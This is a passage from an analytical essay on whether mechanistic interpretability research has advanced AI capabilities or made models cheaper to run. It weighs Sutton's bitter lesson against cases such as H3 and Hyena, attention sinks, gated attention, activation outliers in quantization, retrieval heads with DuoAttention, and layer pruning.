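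A fair experiment would compress the same model with each method to the same memory use or running time, with equal effort spent on tuning. It would then compare accuracy and the computation each method used for compression. The bitter lesson is about a trend, so if it applies here, the general method's lead should grow as researchers give it more computation. The experiment should also test the two methods together. If a general quantization method improves once circuit analysis identifies the components that need precise numbers, then interpretability has reduced the memory or running time needed for a given accuracy, even if the general method wins when each is used alone.

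Even if general compression clearly wins, the cause might differ from the one Sutton describes. In his cases, researchers built their knowledge into a system before it learned. In pruning, the researcher chooses which parts to delete from a structure that training at scale has already produced. If the next model is ten times larger, the researcher can prune that one too, and the earlier pruning won't have held back its training. The choice of parts still depends on human judgement, and a researcher with a mistaken theory of what they do will delete the wrong ones. A general method may therefore win simply because it chooses better.

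A similar point applies to Stephen Casper's remark that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable. His examples of techniques that tend to harm performance include compression and bottlenecks, which force information through a narrow part of the network. These techniques fail if judged by peak performance. But if one of them halves the running cost and loses only a little accuracy, many users will accept the trade.

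Finally, even real and lasting savings may be too small to matter, as a defender might argue, depending on the hardware and how heavily the model is used. A model that needs 26 gigabytes of memory will not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, but a 10 percent reduction brings it to 23.4 gigabytes, so everyone with such a card can run it. The same reduction makes no difference to people with much larger or much smaller cards. Working out which parts of a model can be removed takes the same effort whether the model then answers a thousand requests or a billion, so a 2 percent saving may be worthless to a hobbyist but worthwhile for a large company.

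Small savings can also add up. Ten separate reductions of 10 percent would leave about 35 percent of the original cost if they combined perfectly, which they probably wouldn't. A defender would need to measure the savings from interpretability, minus the cost of the analysis, and have some idea of how well they combine. Comparing the total with how fast costs were falling anyway would show whether interpretability had made a noticeable difference. The participants in the forum debates offered no such measurements, and didn't need them, because they were mostly arguing about performance.

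### Objections to the reply

People disagree about how far Sutton is right about AI in general, and *The Bittersweet Lesson* notes both positive and negative reactions to his essay. Some sceptics of interpretability say that AI is an engineering field, in which researchers learn more efficiently by trying things than by stopping to develop theories. The linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts compares this to epidemiologists saying that they don't need genetics. He accepts that a young theory may deserve scepticism, but thinks scepticism of theory in general is a bad long-term bet.

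Potts (2025) objects more specifically to the assumption that interpretability works by adding structure. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes sceptics who expect simple systems that scale to beat highly customised ones that rely on human knowledge. Potts denies that a proposal based on interpretability has to be customised in this sense, and gives the example of positional encoding, which transformers use to keep track of word order.

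Attention ignores order, so a model using it alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Early transformers added a list of numbers to each token to represent its absolute position in the text. A model that learned these lists from texts of 2,000 tokens had nothing usable for position 2,001. Many later schemes instead make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Rotary encoding, for instance, rotates the two vectors the model compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position. For tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the rotations affect the comparison only through *m* − *n*, so they affect two words five tokens apart in the same way at the start of a long document and at the end.

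According to Potts, researchers identified the limits of absolute encodings and found more scalable schemes by carefully studying the transformer and the representations it learns. The new schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible, and he argues that scaling up the old ones would not have been enough. The researchers learned where the models were failing and changed a general component, without adding knowledge of grammar or of any subject.

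This is a good example of a lasting design change that came out of analysis. Whether it counts against the reply depends on how broadly interpretability is defined. Potts says that interpretability guided this research "in a broad sense", and elsewhere in the essay he extends the term to informal analysis that draws on intuition and trial and error. Someone who reserves the word for the study of features and circuits can accept the facts about positional encodings and still hold the reply. The participant in the H3 debate did something close to this by listing improved positional encodings among the exceptions to the lesson. The claim about the record is false on the broad definition, because interpretability has then contributed to the frontier. It may still be true on the narrow one, though Potts also cites a 2013 case in which a new method for explaining an image classifier's outputs helped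 its inventors find a state-of-the-art design.

Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, has gone further and claimed that the bitter lesson supports its approach. It has a commercial interest in the answer. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Thomas McGrath proposes using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. He illustrates this with a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on this text produces a gradient, which indicates how to change the model to reduce its error. For each feature that a sparse autoencoder has found, Goodfire multiplies the feature's direction by the gradient at that layer, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The resulting scores suggest that the model would get better at mathematics, learn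 to talk like a pirate, and pick up irrelevant habits such as encouraging language.

Goodfire wants to keep the mathematics and leave out the rest. Deleting the pirate component from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training process, and he reports that some exist. He argues that this approach is consistent with the bitter lesson because nobody writes human rules into the network. The additional computation goes into backpropagation, the general procedure that calculates gradients. In a footnote, he says he expects "a dramatically better return to scale".

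A better return to scale means a steeper performance curve, so this is a prediction about the frontier as well as about cost. To test it, Goodfire would have to train models at several budgets with and without its method, counting the computation that the interpretability tools use. McGrath accepts that last condition, writing that any technique used during training must justify the computation it uses, but his essay contains no such comparison. He says that the techniques are early, that the current ones shape relatively simple behaviours, and that researchers still need to understand how well they work in larger models. He expects most of the early benefit in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. There he hopes to avoid the vast datasets that developers now use to counteract unintended lessons, which would lower costs whether or not the return to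 scale improved.

Lucius Bushnaq objects to using interpretability's past effect on capabilities to predict its future effect. In an opinion contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he agrees that mechanistic interpretability had not meaningfully improved capabilities, but attributes this largely to how bad the field still was. He thinks proper alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any numerical optimisation, that performs roughly as well as GPT-2. He expects that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Developers found the current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he sees little sign that these are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. Neel Nanda, who also contributed an opinion, likewise attributes the field's small effect so far mostly to weak methods.

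A defender can reply that weak knowledge was not the problem in Sutton's cases. Chess programmers could draw on centuries of excellent human play, and massive search still won. But this comparison holds only if understanding a neural network is like understanding chess. Programmers put chess knowledge into their systems as content, whereas knowledge of how a network stores and retrieves content could lead to a better general learning method, which is what Sutton recommends looking for. The participant who denied that interpretability had made any major contribution also relied on the bitter lesson, but conceded much of this. They thought that mechanistic understanding has underperformed as a research strategy, but that a sufficiently good understanding might change that.

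Bushnaq's objection leaves open whether the tools will ever become that good, but it makes the empty record much less reassuring about a future in which they do. The danger of cheaper capability may also arrive before the danger of higher peak capability. To skip a redundant step, an engineer needs to understand only that step and what depends on it, which is far less than Bushnaq's standard of writing the whole model by hand.

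### What follows if the premises are true

Suppose all four premises hold, without the exceptions that "almost" allows. Let *B* be the largest training budget anyone has. Then no interpretability finding raises the best performance a developer can reach with a budget of *B*. In the notation of the performance curve, *g*(*B*) ≤ *B*.

This also rules out some savings. Suppose a new method matches the old best performance for less than *B* and keeps improving with further spending. A developer who spent all of *B* on it would beat the old best, which contradicts the premises. So if the reply is sound, interpretability will not yield a method that trains frontier-level models more cheaply and also keeps improving. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary distillation because distillation doesn't keep improving far beyond the teacher.

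A finding can still save compute below the frontier. In the earlier example, the largest budget is 100,000 units and the best error is 0.316. Suppose a finding multiplies effective compute by 4 at a budget of 100 units, by about 2.5 at 1,000, by about 1.6 at 10,000, and by 1 at 100,000, which is no gain. The best error doesn't change, and a researcher could truthfully report that the advantage had not persisted with scaling. But a small developer with 100 units can now reach the error that used to require 400.

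The argument applies even less to cheaper inference, because the training curve doesn't include the cost of a query. A compression method could cut that cost by three quarters without making any of the premises false. The premises therefore support the conclusion that a given interpretability finding is unlikely to raise the frontier, but they give no basis for estimating how much such findings will reduce the cost of running models or of reaching performance below the frontier.

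## Checking findings that changed model architecture

The 2023 argument over H3 was about whether designs like it would ever reach the best models. Measurements in the papers on H3 and its successors show fairly clearly what kind of gain the designs offered. *Attention sinks*, tokens that draw a lot of attention without carrying useful content, are a good comparison because work on them has changed how developers build some large models.

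### From induction heads to H3

Given the sequence `a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a`, an induction head makes `2` the likely next token, because `2` followed the earlier `a`. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* identified such heads by showing models a string of random tokens twice and checking which heads copied from the first pass during the second. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be reproducing a phrase it memorised in training.

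"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also gained most of their ability to use context. The evidence that induction heads are responsible for most of that ability was strong and causal only for small models made entirely of attention layers, and mainly correlational for large models.

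Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this work to investigate why *state space models* were worse than transformers at language. A state space model reads a text token by token and updates a fixed-size memory *x*ᵢ by the rule *x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is the current input and training sets the matrices *A* and *B*. Producing another token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas a transformer's key-value cache grows with the text.

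Fu and colleagues gave small two-layer models two artificial tests. In the induction head test, a special token appears twice in a 30-token sequence, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. Attention scored 100 percent, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8. The other test, *associative recall*, uses letter and number pairs like those above. Attention again scored 100 percent, and the state space models scored 86 and 78.

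They concluded that state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of the text. The H3 layer adds both abilities. One component keeps a record of the most recent tokens, so it can detect that the 2 has just followed an "a". A multiplication lets the 2 through only in that case, and another component stores it. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases the 2. With this layer, the scores rose to 100 and 99.8 percent.

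The finding about induction heads gave Fu and colleagues their tests and a reason to care about the results, but not the design of their layer. They didn't reproduce the two-head circuit, and they describe the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation of ordinary attention that takes less compute.

They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same 50 billion tokens of web text and measured their *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The transformer reached 20.6 and H3 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, an earlier state space design meant for language. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

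Most of the hybrid's apparent gain in quality came from combining attention with a state space model. Fu and colleagues also put two attention layers into Gated State Spaces, and that hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8. Replacing the Gated State Spaces layer with H3, the layer that the induction head tests had inspired, lowered perplexity by 3.0 points without attention but only 0.2 points with it.

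### The saving on long inputs

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 by allowing more rounds of multiplication and more flexible filters. They credit interpretability research more openly than Fu and colleagues do, describing their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the recall test harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. From the results they identified three properties of attention they wanted to keep: its operation depends on the input, its parameter count doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two positions.

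Hyena's computation, like H3's, grows as *n* log *n* instead of *n*² for a text of *n* tokens. At 65,536 tokens, *n*² is about 4.3 billion and *n* log₂ *n* is about 1.05 million, a ratio of 4,096.

Poli and colleagues measured a Hyena layer as 100 times faster than FlashAttention at about 65,536 tokens, where the formula gives a ratio of 4,096. At 8,192 tokens, they measured it as twice as fast, where the formula gives 630. The measured speedups are smaller because the formula omits constant factors and Hyena uses graphics processors less efficiently than attention does. They found that Hyena becomes faster than FlashAttention only somewhere between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On shorter texts, it takes longer even though it does fewer operations.

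Savings in training were much smaller. At 355 million parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens, Hyena came within 0.1 points of a GPT-style transformer's perplexity with 18 percent fewer operations. Poli and colleagues round this to 20 percent. Their smaller Hyena saved almost nothing, partly because it had more parameters than the transformer (153 million versus 125 million).

The percentage also depends on the model's width, *d*. Hyena avoids only the comparisons between tokens, which take computation per token that grows with *n* times *d*. Most of the remaining computation per token grows with *d*². The possible reduction therefore depends on *n*/*d*, so a network ten times as wide needs texts about ten times as long to get the same percentage. Leading models are much wider than the ones in these experiments, so the 18 percent would shrink unless developers also trained on longer texts.

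H3's generation speed followed the same pattern. The 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text 1.5 times as fast as a transformer after a 512-token prompt, and 2.4 times as fast after a 1,536-token prompt. Some of the speed of these designs comes from optimizing code for the hardware, which does not draw on interpretability. Fu and colleagues wrote a new algorithm for the convolutions and also used it to double the speed of an older state space model.

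### What the recall test missed

H3 and Hyena scored nearly perfectly on the artificial tests, which suggested that they had closed the gap with attention. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which shares authors with the H3 paper, checked this by training 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data. At around 360 million parameters, attention still did best, with a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. The transformer in *Zoology* followed the design of Meta's Llama models, with rotary position encoding, while Poli and colleagues had used a plainer GPT-style model. The stronger baseline probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results.

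Arora and colleagues attributed most of the gap to recall. They picked out tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These were 6.4 percent of the tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the average difference in quality. A 70-million-parameter transformer predicted them better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

The artificial tests had been too easy. They used a small vocabulary and asked one question per sequence, always at the same position. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, and it can be ambiguous. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* points out that a word such as "San" may have several continuations within one text. Passing the tests showed that H3 could recall in principle, but not that it could do so efficiently in ordinary language.

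*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called Based in response. It applies linear attention to the whole text and exact attention to the 64 most recent tokens. The table gives the paper's results for models of about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, including Mamba, a leading state space model of the time. FDA and SWDE test how well a model extracts facts from documents, which requires recall. The common-sense questions are short and require little recall.

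| | Perplexity | FDA accuracy (%) | SWDE accuracy (%) | Common-sense average (%) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 0.99 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 46.7 | 24.28 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 46.8 | 25.69 |

Based generates text about 24 times as fast as the transformer and is almost as good by perplexity, but it gets only a third as many FDA answers right. A developer who looked only at perplexity or the common-sense score would think the extra speed came with almost no loss of quality. The speed advantage also depends on the set-up, and was only twofold at 360 million parameters.

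Better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. Arora and colleagues prove that any model reading a text in order needs memory that grows at least in proportion to the input's length to solve their recall task exactly. A model with fixed-size memory will eventually lose something it needs to answer a later question. Hybrids avoid the problem by keeping some attention. In *Zoology*, applying attention only at selected tokens closed 97.4 percent of the gap, while computation grew more slowly than the square of the input's length.

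### How the H3 line does on the four questions

This work didn't require a stronger model to learn from, so it isn't distillation. In controlled comparisons with the same model size and training data, the designs without any attention came close to the transformer or did worse, and the hybrids sometimes did better. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters and a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size that another group had trained. That hybrid was far too small to test the design at the frontier, since GPT-3 had reached 175 billion parameters two years earlier.

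The speed advantage increases with the length of the text. Arora and colleagues found that the weakness in recall persisted in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters.

The case people most often cite as interpretability research contributing to capability was therefore mainly a claim that models could process long texts with fewer computing resources and, ideally, similar quality. Developers could still raise peak capability indirectly by using the saved resources to process inputs that were previously too long. But the original papers don't show a model more capable than the previous best.

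### Attention sinks

Researchers discovered attention sinks because a chatbot that runs for days can't keep every token in its key-value cache. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that keeping only the most recent tokens, say 1,024, gives poor accuracy. The models had been putting much of their attention on the first few tokens of the text, the attention sinks, almost regardless of what those tokens were, and they failed once the cache dropped them. Keeping several initial tokens together with the recent ones restored stable performance without retraining.

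The explanation is that a head's attention weights always add up to one. The head gives each token a score *s*, and the token's weight is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens. When no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 1,023 others have a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the first token receives 2,981/4,004, or 74 percent, of the weight. If the cache drops it and adds another token with a score of 0, each remaining token's weight rises from 1/4,004 to 1/1,024. The head then passes on nearly four times as much of each token, although none has become more relevant.

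The researchers then tested whether a model could learn to use one dedicated sink. They trained two models of 160 million parameters for 143,000 steps each, and put an extra token at the start of every training text for one of them. The results differ by what one measures:

- *Quality.* The two training curves were similar, so the extra token neither improved nor harmed ordinary prediction in any obvious way.
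- *Stability.* The model trained with the sink token stayed accurate over long streams with that token alone. The ordinary model needed several initial tokens.
- *Memory.* The cache stays the same size however long the conversation lasts. After 65,536 tokens, a cache of 1,024 is one sixty-fourth the size of a full one.

The model can keep generating text indefinitely, but it can't use text that has left the cache, so it can't answer a question about something from yesterday. The lower bound that Arora and colleagues proved applies here too. At this stage the finding made existing capability cheaper to run by saving memory, but only for people who could do without the old text.

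Later designs build the remedy into the network. A *learned sink* adds a trained constant to the sum in the denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. In the example, a constant of 2,981 would have the same effect as the first token. *Gated attention* multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token, so the network can turn off a head whose output isn't useful.

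Gated attention is the better candidate for advancing the frontier. In 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team compared many ways of adding gates, using models with up to 15 billion parameters. Their preferred gate lowered perplexity, raised benchmark scores, and greatly reduced attention sinks. It also let them train with larger parameter updates without the run breaking down. The gate alone doesn't reduce memory use, because the key-value cache stays the same size.

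Gated attention gives better quality from the same training data, which is a performance effect at that budget. Its effect on stability could matter more in the largest runs, where a breakdown is most expensive. Nobody has published a comparison at the largest budgets, so gated attention hasn't yet passed the frontier test, though it may.

### What has reached large models since 2023

The participant in the 2023 debate claimed that no advance credited to interpretability had persisted with scaling. This has held up less well than the participant's other claim about the record. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which use a learned sink in every attention head. The larger one has about 120 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released a month later, uses gated attention in a quarter of its layers and a form of linear attention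 in the rest.

The hybrid design that did well in the H3 paper has survived in large models, although the original H3 layer has not. When Arora and colleagues included H3 in their comparison with Based, it answered 0.64 percent of the FDA questions correctly, against 58 percent for a transformer of the same size. But Mamba, which shares an author with H3, took over part of H3's structure, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers.

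None of this disproves the claim about state-of-the-art models. The open-weight models above were strong for their size and price, but they were not the best of their time. The companies with the best models mostly keep their architectures secret, so those models may use gates, sinks or state space layers without outsiders knowing.

### Citation, inspiration and need

Citing a finding, being inspired by it, and depending on it for a design are three different things. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to both H3 and Based. For Based, the direct evidence is mainly citation. Arora and colleagues cite the induction head paper for the point that attention is good at recall and as one source of their test, but they justify the new design with their own measurements of where efficient models fail. Inspiration is well documented for H3 and Hyena, both in the papers and in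 what their authors told Hobbhahn and Chan.

It is much harder to show that interpretability was needed. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan count the two papers among the few cases of gains that would not have happened without it. That seems to give interpretability too much credit. *Zoology* recounts that researchers were building networks for associative recall in 1969 and 1982, and that others used versions of the associative recall test on new architectures from 2014 onwards. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the test. Someone could also have found the weakness without looking inside a network, by checking which tokens the efficient models predicted badly, as Arora and colleagues later did.

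On the other hand, the test had been available for years, and Gated State Spaces still introduced a language model that did badly on it. The induction head work gave people a reason to think the test measured something important about language. That work may well have led to H3 sooner, perhaps by months, but the papers don't show by how much.

H3's designers also needed only a description of what induction heads do, not an analysis of the parameters that do it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* later provided such an analysis for a simplified transformer. It proves that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space and finds that only three of them account for the head's appearance. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the input length. A developer might someday use that result to plan training on long texts.

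The link from attention sinks to later models is easier to document, since OpenAI compares the learned term in gpt-oss to attention sinks in its description of the model. It is more doubtful that this counts as spillover. The 2023 researchers studied attention patterns so that models could run on long streams, which makes the saving the purpose of the work rather than a side effect. Potts includes the study of attention sinks in interpretability, but the finding didn't come from safety work, so it doesn't support worries about what safety researchers publish. The link from attention sinks to gated attention is even weaker, because gates were standard in LSTMs long before anyone described a sink, and the Qwen team could have tried them just to see whether they helped.

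## Checking findings that make existing models cheaper to run

A developer can use H3 or gated attention only by training a new model. Most people who run language models start with one that is already trained, and they save money if it can run with less memory or fewer operations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys practical uses of mechanistic interpretability and lists many methods for reducing memory or operations. Some skip parts of the computation that contribute little to the answer. Others store the sensitive parts of a model at higher numerical precision than the rest. For each method, we can ask how much it saves and whether anyone had to understand the model to get the saving.

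### Very large activations

A common way to quantize numbers to 8 bits is to divide every number in a block by the block's largest absolute value, multiply by 127, and round to a whole number. If the largest value is 3, an activation of 0.2 becomes 8.47, which rounds to 8 and converts back to 0.19. If the block also contains a value of 60, the same activation becomes 0.42, which rounds to 0, so its original value is lost.

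Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that large transformers routinely produce such values. Once the models they studied reached about 6.7 billion parameters, every layer contained outliers up to 20 times larger than the values in other dimensions. A single input sequence produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six dimensions. Setting those dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1 percent.

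Dettmers and colleagues therefore split each multiplication in two. They compute the outlier dimensions with 16-bit numbers and the rest, over 99.9 percent of the values, with 8-bit numbers. This cut the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96. The table gives perplexity on web text at three model sizes. The plain methods don't treat outliers differently from other values, and "best plain" is the most accurate of the five plain methods the researchers tried.

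| | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Simplest plain 8-bit method | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Best plain 8-bit method | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| Outliers kept at 16 bits | 14.43 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Using knowledge of the outliers did not improve perplexity at 2.7 billion parameters, but lowered it by about one point at 13 billion. With the best method that ignored the outliers, the 13-billion-parameter model performed slightly worse than one half its size. The saving is mainly in memory. The extra steps can slow down models below 6.7 billion parameters, although multiplications as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model ran about twice as fast.

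This probably does not count as spillover from interpretability. The method finds outliers by checking which dimensions contain a value of 6 or more, which does not require knowing what those dimensions do. The influence also seems to have run from engineering to interpretability. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) traces research on large activations back to failures of low-precision inference. Engineers found the outliers when their compressed models broke, and explanations of why the outliers exist came later. The engineers would very likely have found them without any interpretability research.

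The finding soon influenced pruning as well. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) cites the outliers as a reason to consider each weight's inputs too. Its method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input activations and deletes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose a weight of 0.1 receives inputs of size 50, and a weight of 0.8 receives inputs of size 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1 first, but Wanda deletes the 0.8 first because its product is 0.8 and the other weight's is 5. Wanda did much better than magnitude pruning on Llama models without any retraining, and it was competitive with a method that needs far more computation and also adjusts the remaining weights.

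Models can also depend heavily on a few individual weights, called "super weights". *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing them caused catastrophic damage in all five models for which an earlier study had published their positions. But zeroing the largest weights in two models had no effect, so searching by size does not reliably find super weights in newer models.

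### Later fixes for outliers

Later methods change the weights and activations before quantizing them. SmoothQuant divides each activation channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. With a constant of 20, a channel that reaches 60 shrinks to 3 and its weights grow by a factor of 20, so their product stays the same.

QuaRot uses a rotation instead. If *X* is the activations, *W* the weights and *Q* a rotation, then *XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*), so the output doesn't change. If *Q* mixes all the channels evenly, it spreads each outlier across them. For example, a lone value of 64 among 4,096 channels becomes 4,096 values of size 1, because 64/√4096 = 1. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls QuaRot a breakthrough in quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits.

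QuaRot does not require knowing which channels contain the outliers. It replaces a specific fact about the model with a uniform procedure, as a defender of general methods would expect. Specific facts have since become useful again because rotation works less well on *massive activations*, which exceed 100 and are more than 1,000 times the median. Rotating a lone value of 6,400 produces 4,096 values near either +100 or −100, with the ordinary activations adding small variations around them. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels, and most of them fall in the empty gap between the two clusters. *SignRot* (2026) adjusts the rotation for this case. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, it found massive outliers in only two to six layers, on at most about three tokens per sequence.

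All these fixes lose their value if developers train models without outliers. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), one group has already trained such a model, with 1.4 billion parameters, by changing the algorithm that adjusts the weights. *G²PTQ* reports that gated attention also eliminates massive activations.

Other changes to the architecture have not helped. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 million and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the outlier formed again inside that channel. *OCGQuant* (2026) also found outliers in every model it evaluated, with the most extreme in the Qwen3 family. The fixes therefore remain useful for many current open-weight models, but a change in training methods could make these fixes obsolete fairly quickly.

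### Attention heads that retrieve

Research on *retrieval heads* is a better example of interpretability making models cheaper to run. Inspired by induction heads, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that let a model find one fact in a long document, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in irrelevant text and asked the model about it. Each time the model generated a token from the hidden sentence, they checked whether a head was giving most of its attention to that token in the document. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies in this way, so a head that copies 9 out of 10 scores 0.9.

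The researchers ran about 600 tests on each model, and only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 percent, while switching off random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up the answer. It also got worse at problems it solved step by step, because it could no longer refer back to the question. Answers it gave directly from memory hardly changed.

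Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, used this division to save memory. Heads that matter for retrieval keep a full key-value cache. The other heads mostly attend to recent tokens and attention sinks, so they keep only those. To sort the heads, Xiao and colleagues gave each one an adjustable number α between 0 and 1 and computed its output as a mixture:

output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens only)

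They trained only the α values, for 2,000 steps, on long texts containing ten random passkeys that the model had to recall. The training penalised any change in the model's final activations while it recalled the passkeys, and also penalised high α values. Heads that still had a high α at the end kept their full cache.

Llama-2-7B performed about as well as before on most long-document tasks when only a quarter of its heads kept a full cache. Llama-3-8B needed a full cache for half of its heads. Both shares are much higher than the 3 to 6 percent of heads that Wu and colleagues identified with their retrieval score. If 5 percent had been enough, the cache for a long text could have shrunk almost twentyfold. The retrieval score counts only visible copying, whereas DuoAttention measures how much the output changes when a head loses its full cache. Some heads evidently need the older tokens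 for something other than copying.

### The memory calculation

The saving can be calculated for Llama-2-7B on a 32,000-token input, which a version adapted for long texts can handle. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, each consisting of 128 two-byte numbers.

- *Per head and token:* 2 × 128 × 2 = 512 bytes.
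- *Full cache:* 512 × 1,024 × 32,000 = 16.8 gigabytes.
- *Full cache for a quarter of the heads:* 512 × 256 × 32,000 = 4.2 gigabytes.
- *Short cache for the other heads:* 512 × 768 × 320 = 0.1 gigabytes, with 64 initial and 256 recent tokens, as in Xiao and colleagues' long-document tests.

DuoAttention shrinks the cache from 16.8 to 4.3 gigabytes, a factor of 3.9. It doesn't reduce the 13.5 gigabytes that the model's parameters take up, so total memory falls from 30.3 to 17.8 gigabytes, a factor of 1.7. The model then fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of needing one with more than 30. With longer inputs the cache makes up more of the total, and the largest reduction in total memory that Xiao and colleagues measured for this model was a factor of 2.55. With DuoAttention, the model also generated text up to 2.18 times as fast.

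The gain is much smaller on the newer Llama-3-8B. That model uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer stores 8 sets instead of 32. Its full cache for 32,000 tokens takes 4.2 gigabytes, about as much as the older model's cache after DuoAttention. DuoAttention keeps half of this cache in full, which saves 2.1 gigabytes, compared with 12.5 on the older model, and reduces total memory, including parameters, by only about 10 percent.

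Sharing also makes the heads harder to sort, because if one head in a group of four needs the older tokens, the whole group has to keep them. If a quarter of heads need them and are scattered at random, 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent, of the groups contain at least one such head. Xiao and colleagues needed only 50 percent of groups to keep the older tokens, so the heads that need them are probably somewhat clustered.

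The saving on Llama-3-8B grows with input length, up to a factor of 1.67. At a million tokens, the model's full cache would need 137 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte processor can hold, so halving it is still valuable.

### Layers that change little

Removing a whole layer saves both computation and memory. Each layer in a transformer adds the output of its attention heads and neurons to a running total, the *residual stream*, which it passes to the next layer. If a layer's contribution is small, the next layer receives nearly the same input with or without that layer.

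*Block Influence*, one of the measures that Zhang and colleagues describe, is one minus the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its output. If the input has length 10 and the layer adds a perpendicular contribution of length 1, the cosine is 10/√101, or about 0.995, and the Block Influence is about 0.005. An engineer calculates this for every layer on some sample text and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Deleting 8 of 32 similar layers removes a quarter of the layers' computation, parameters and key-value cache.

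Other methods skip different layers for different inputs. GateSkip trains gates that let the model bypass a layer when that layer's contribution isn't needed. In *early exit*, the model makes its prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the rest. If a 32-layer model stops at layer 16 for half its tokens, it does three quarters of the usual layer computation. Some of that saving may be lost, because later tokens that go through all the layers need keys and values that the skipped layers never calculated.

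Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal but give no figures for any of these methods. Block Influence also calls for caution, because a small change in the residual stream can matter a great deal. Similarly, the outlier dimensions make up only about 0.1 percent of a model's activations, but the model can't work without them. Zhang and colleagues also report that in mixture-of-experts models, a few "super experts" are essential for logical reasoning and pruning them is catastrophic.

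Block Influence doesn't depend on any theory of what a layer does. Zhang and colleagues classify it, along with most of the other efficiency methods, as "magnitude analysis", their term for scoring parts of a model by the size of some number. One method for deciding which layers need more bits uses kurtosis, a standard measure of how often extreme values occur. LSAQ, another method for the same task, is closer to interpretability proper. It translates each layer's activations into the words the model would predict from them, then compares those words between layers to find which layers are sensitive.

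### Reasoning tokens that can go

Each token of a model's written reasoning costs time and memory. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, tested whether models could leave some of the tokens out:

1. The model solves training problems step by step, and the researchers discard the wrong answers.
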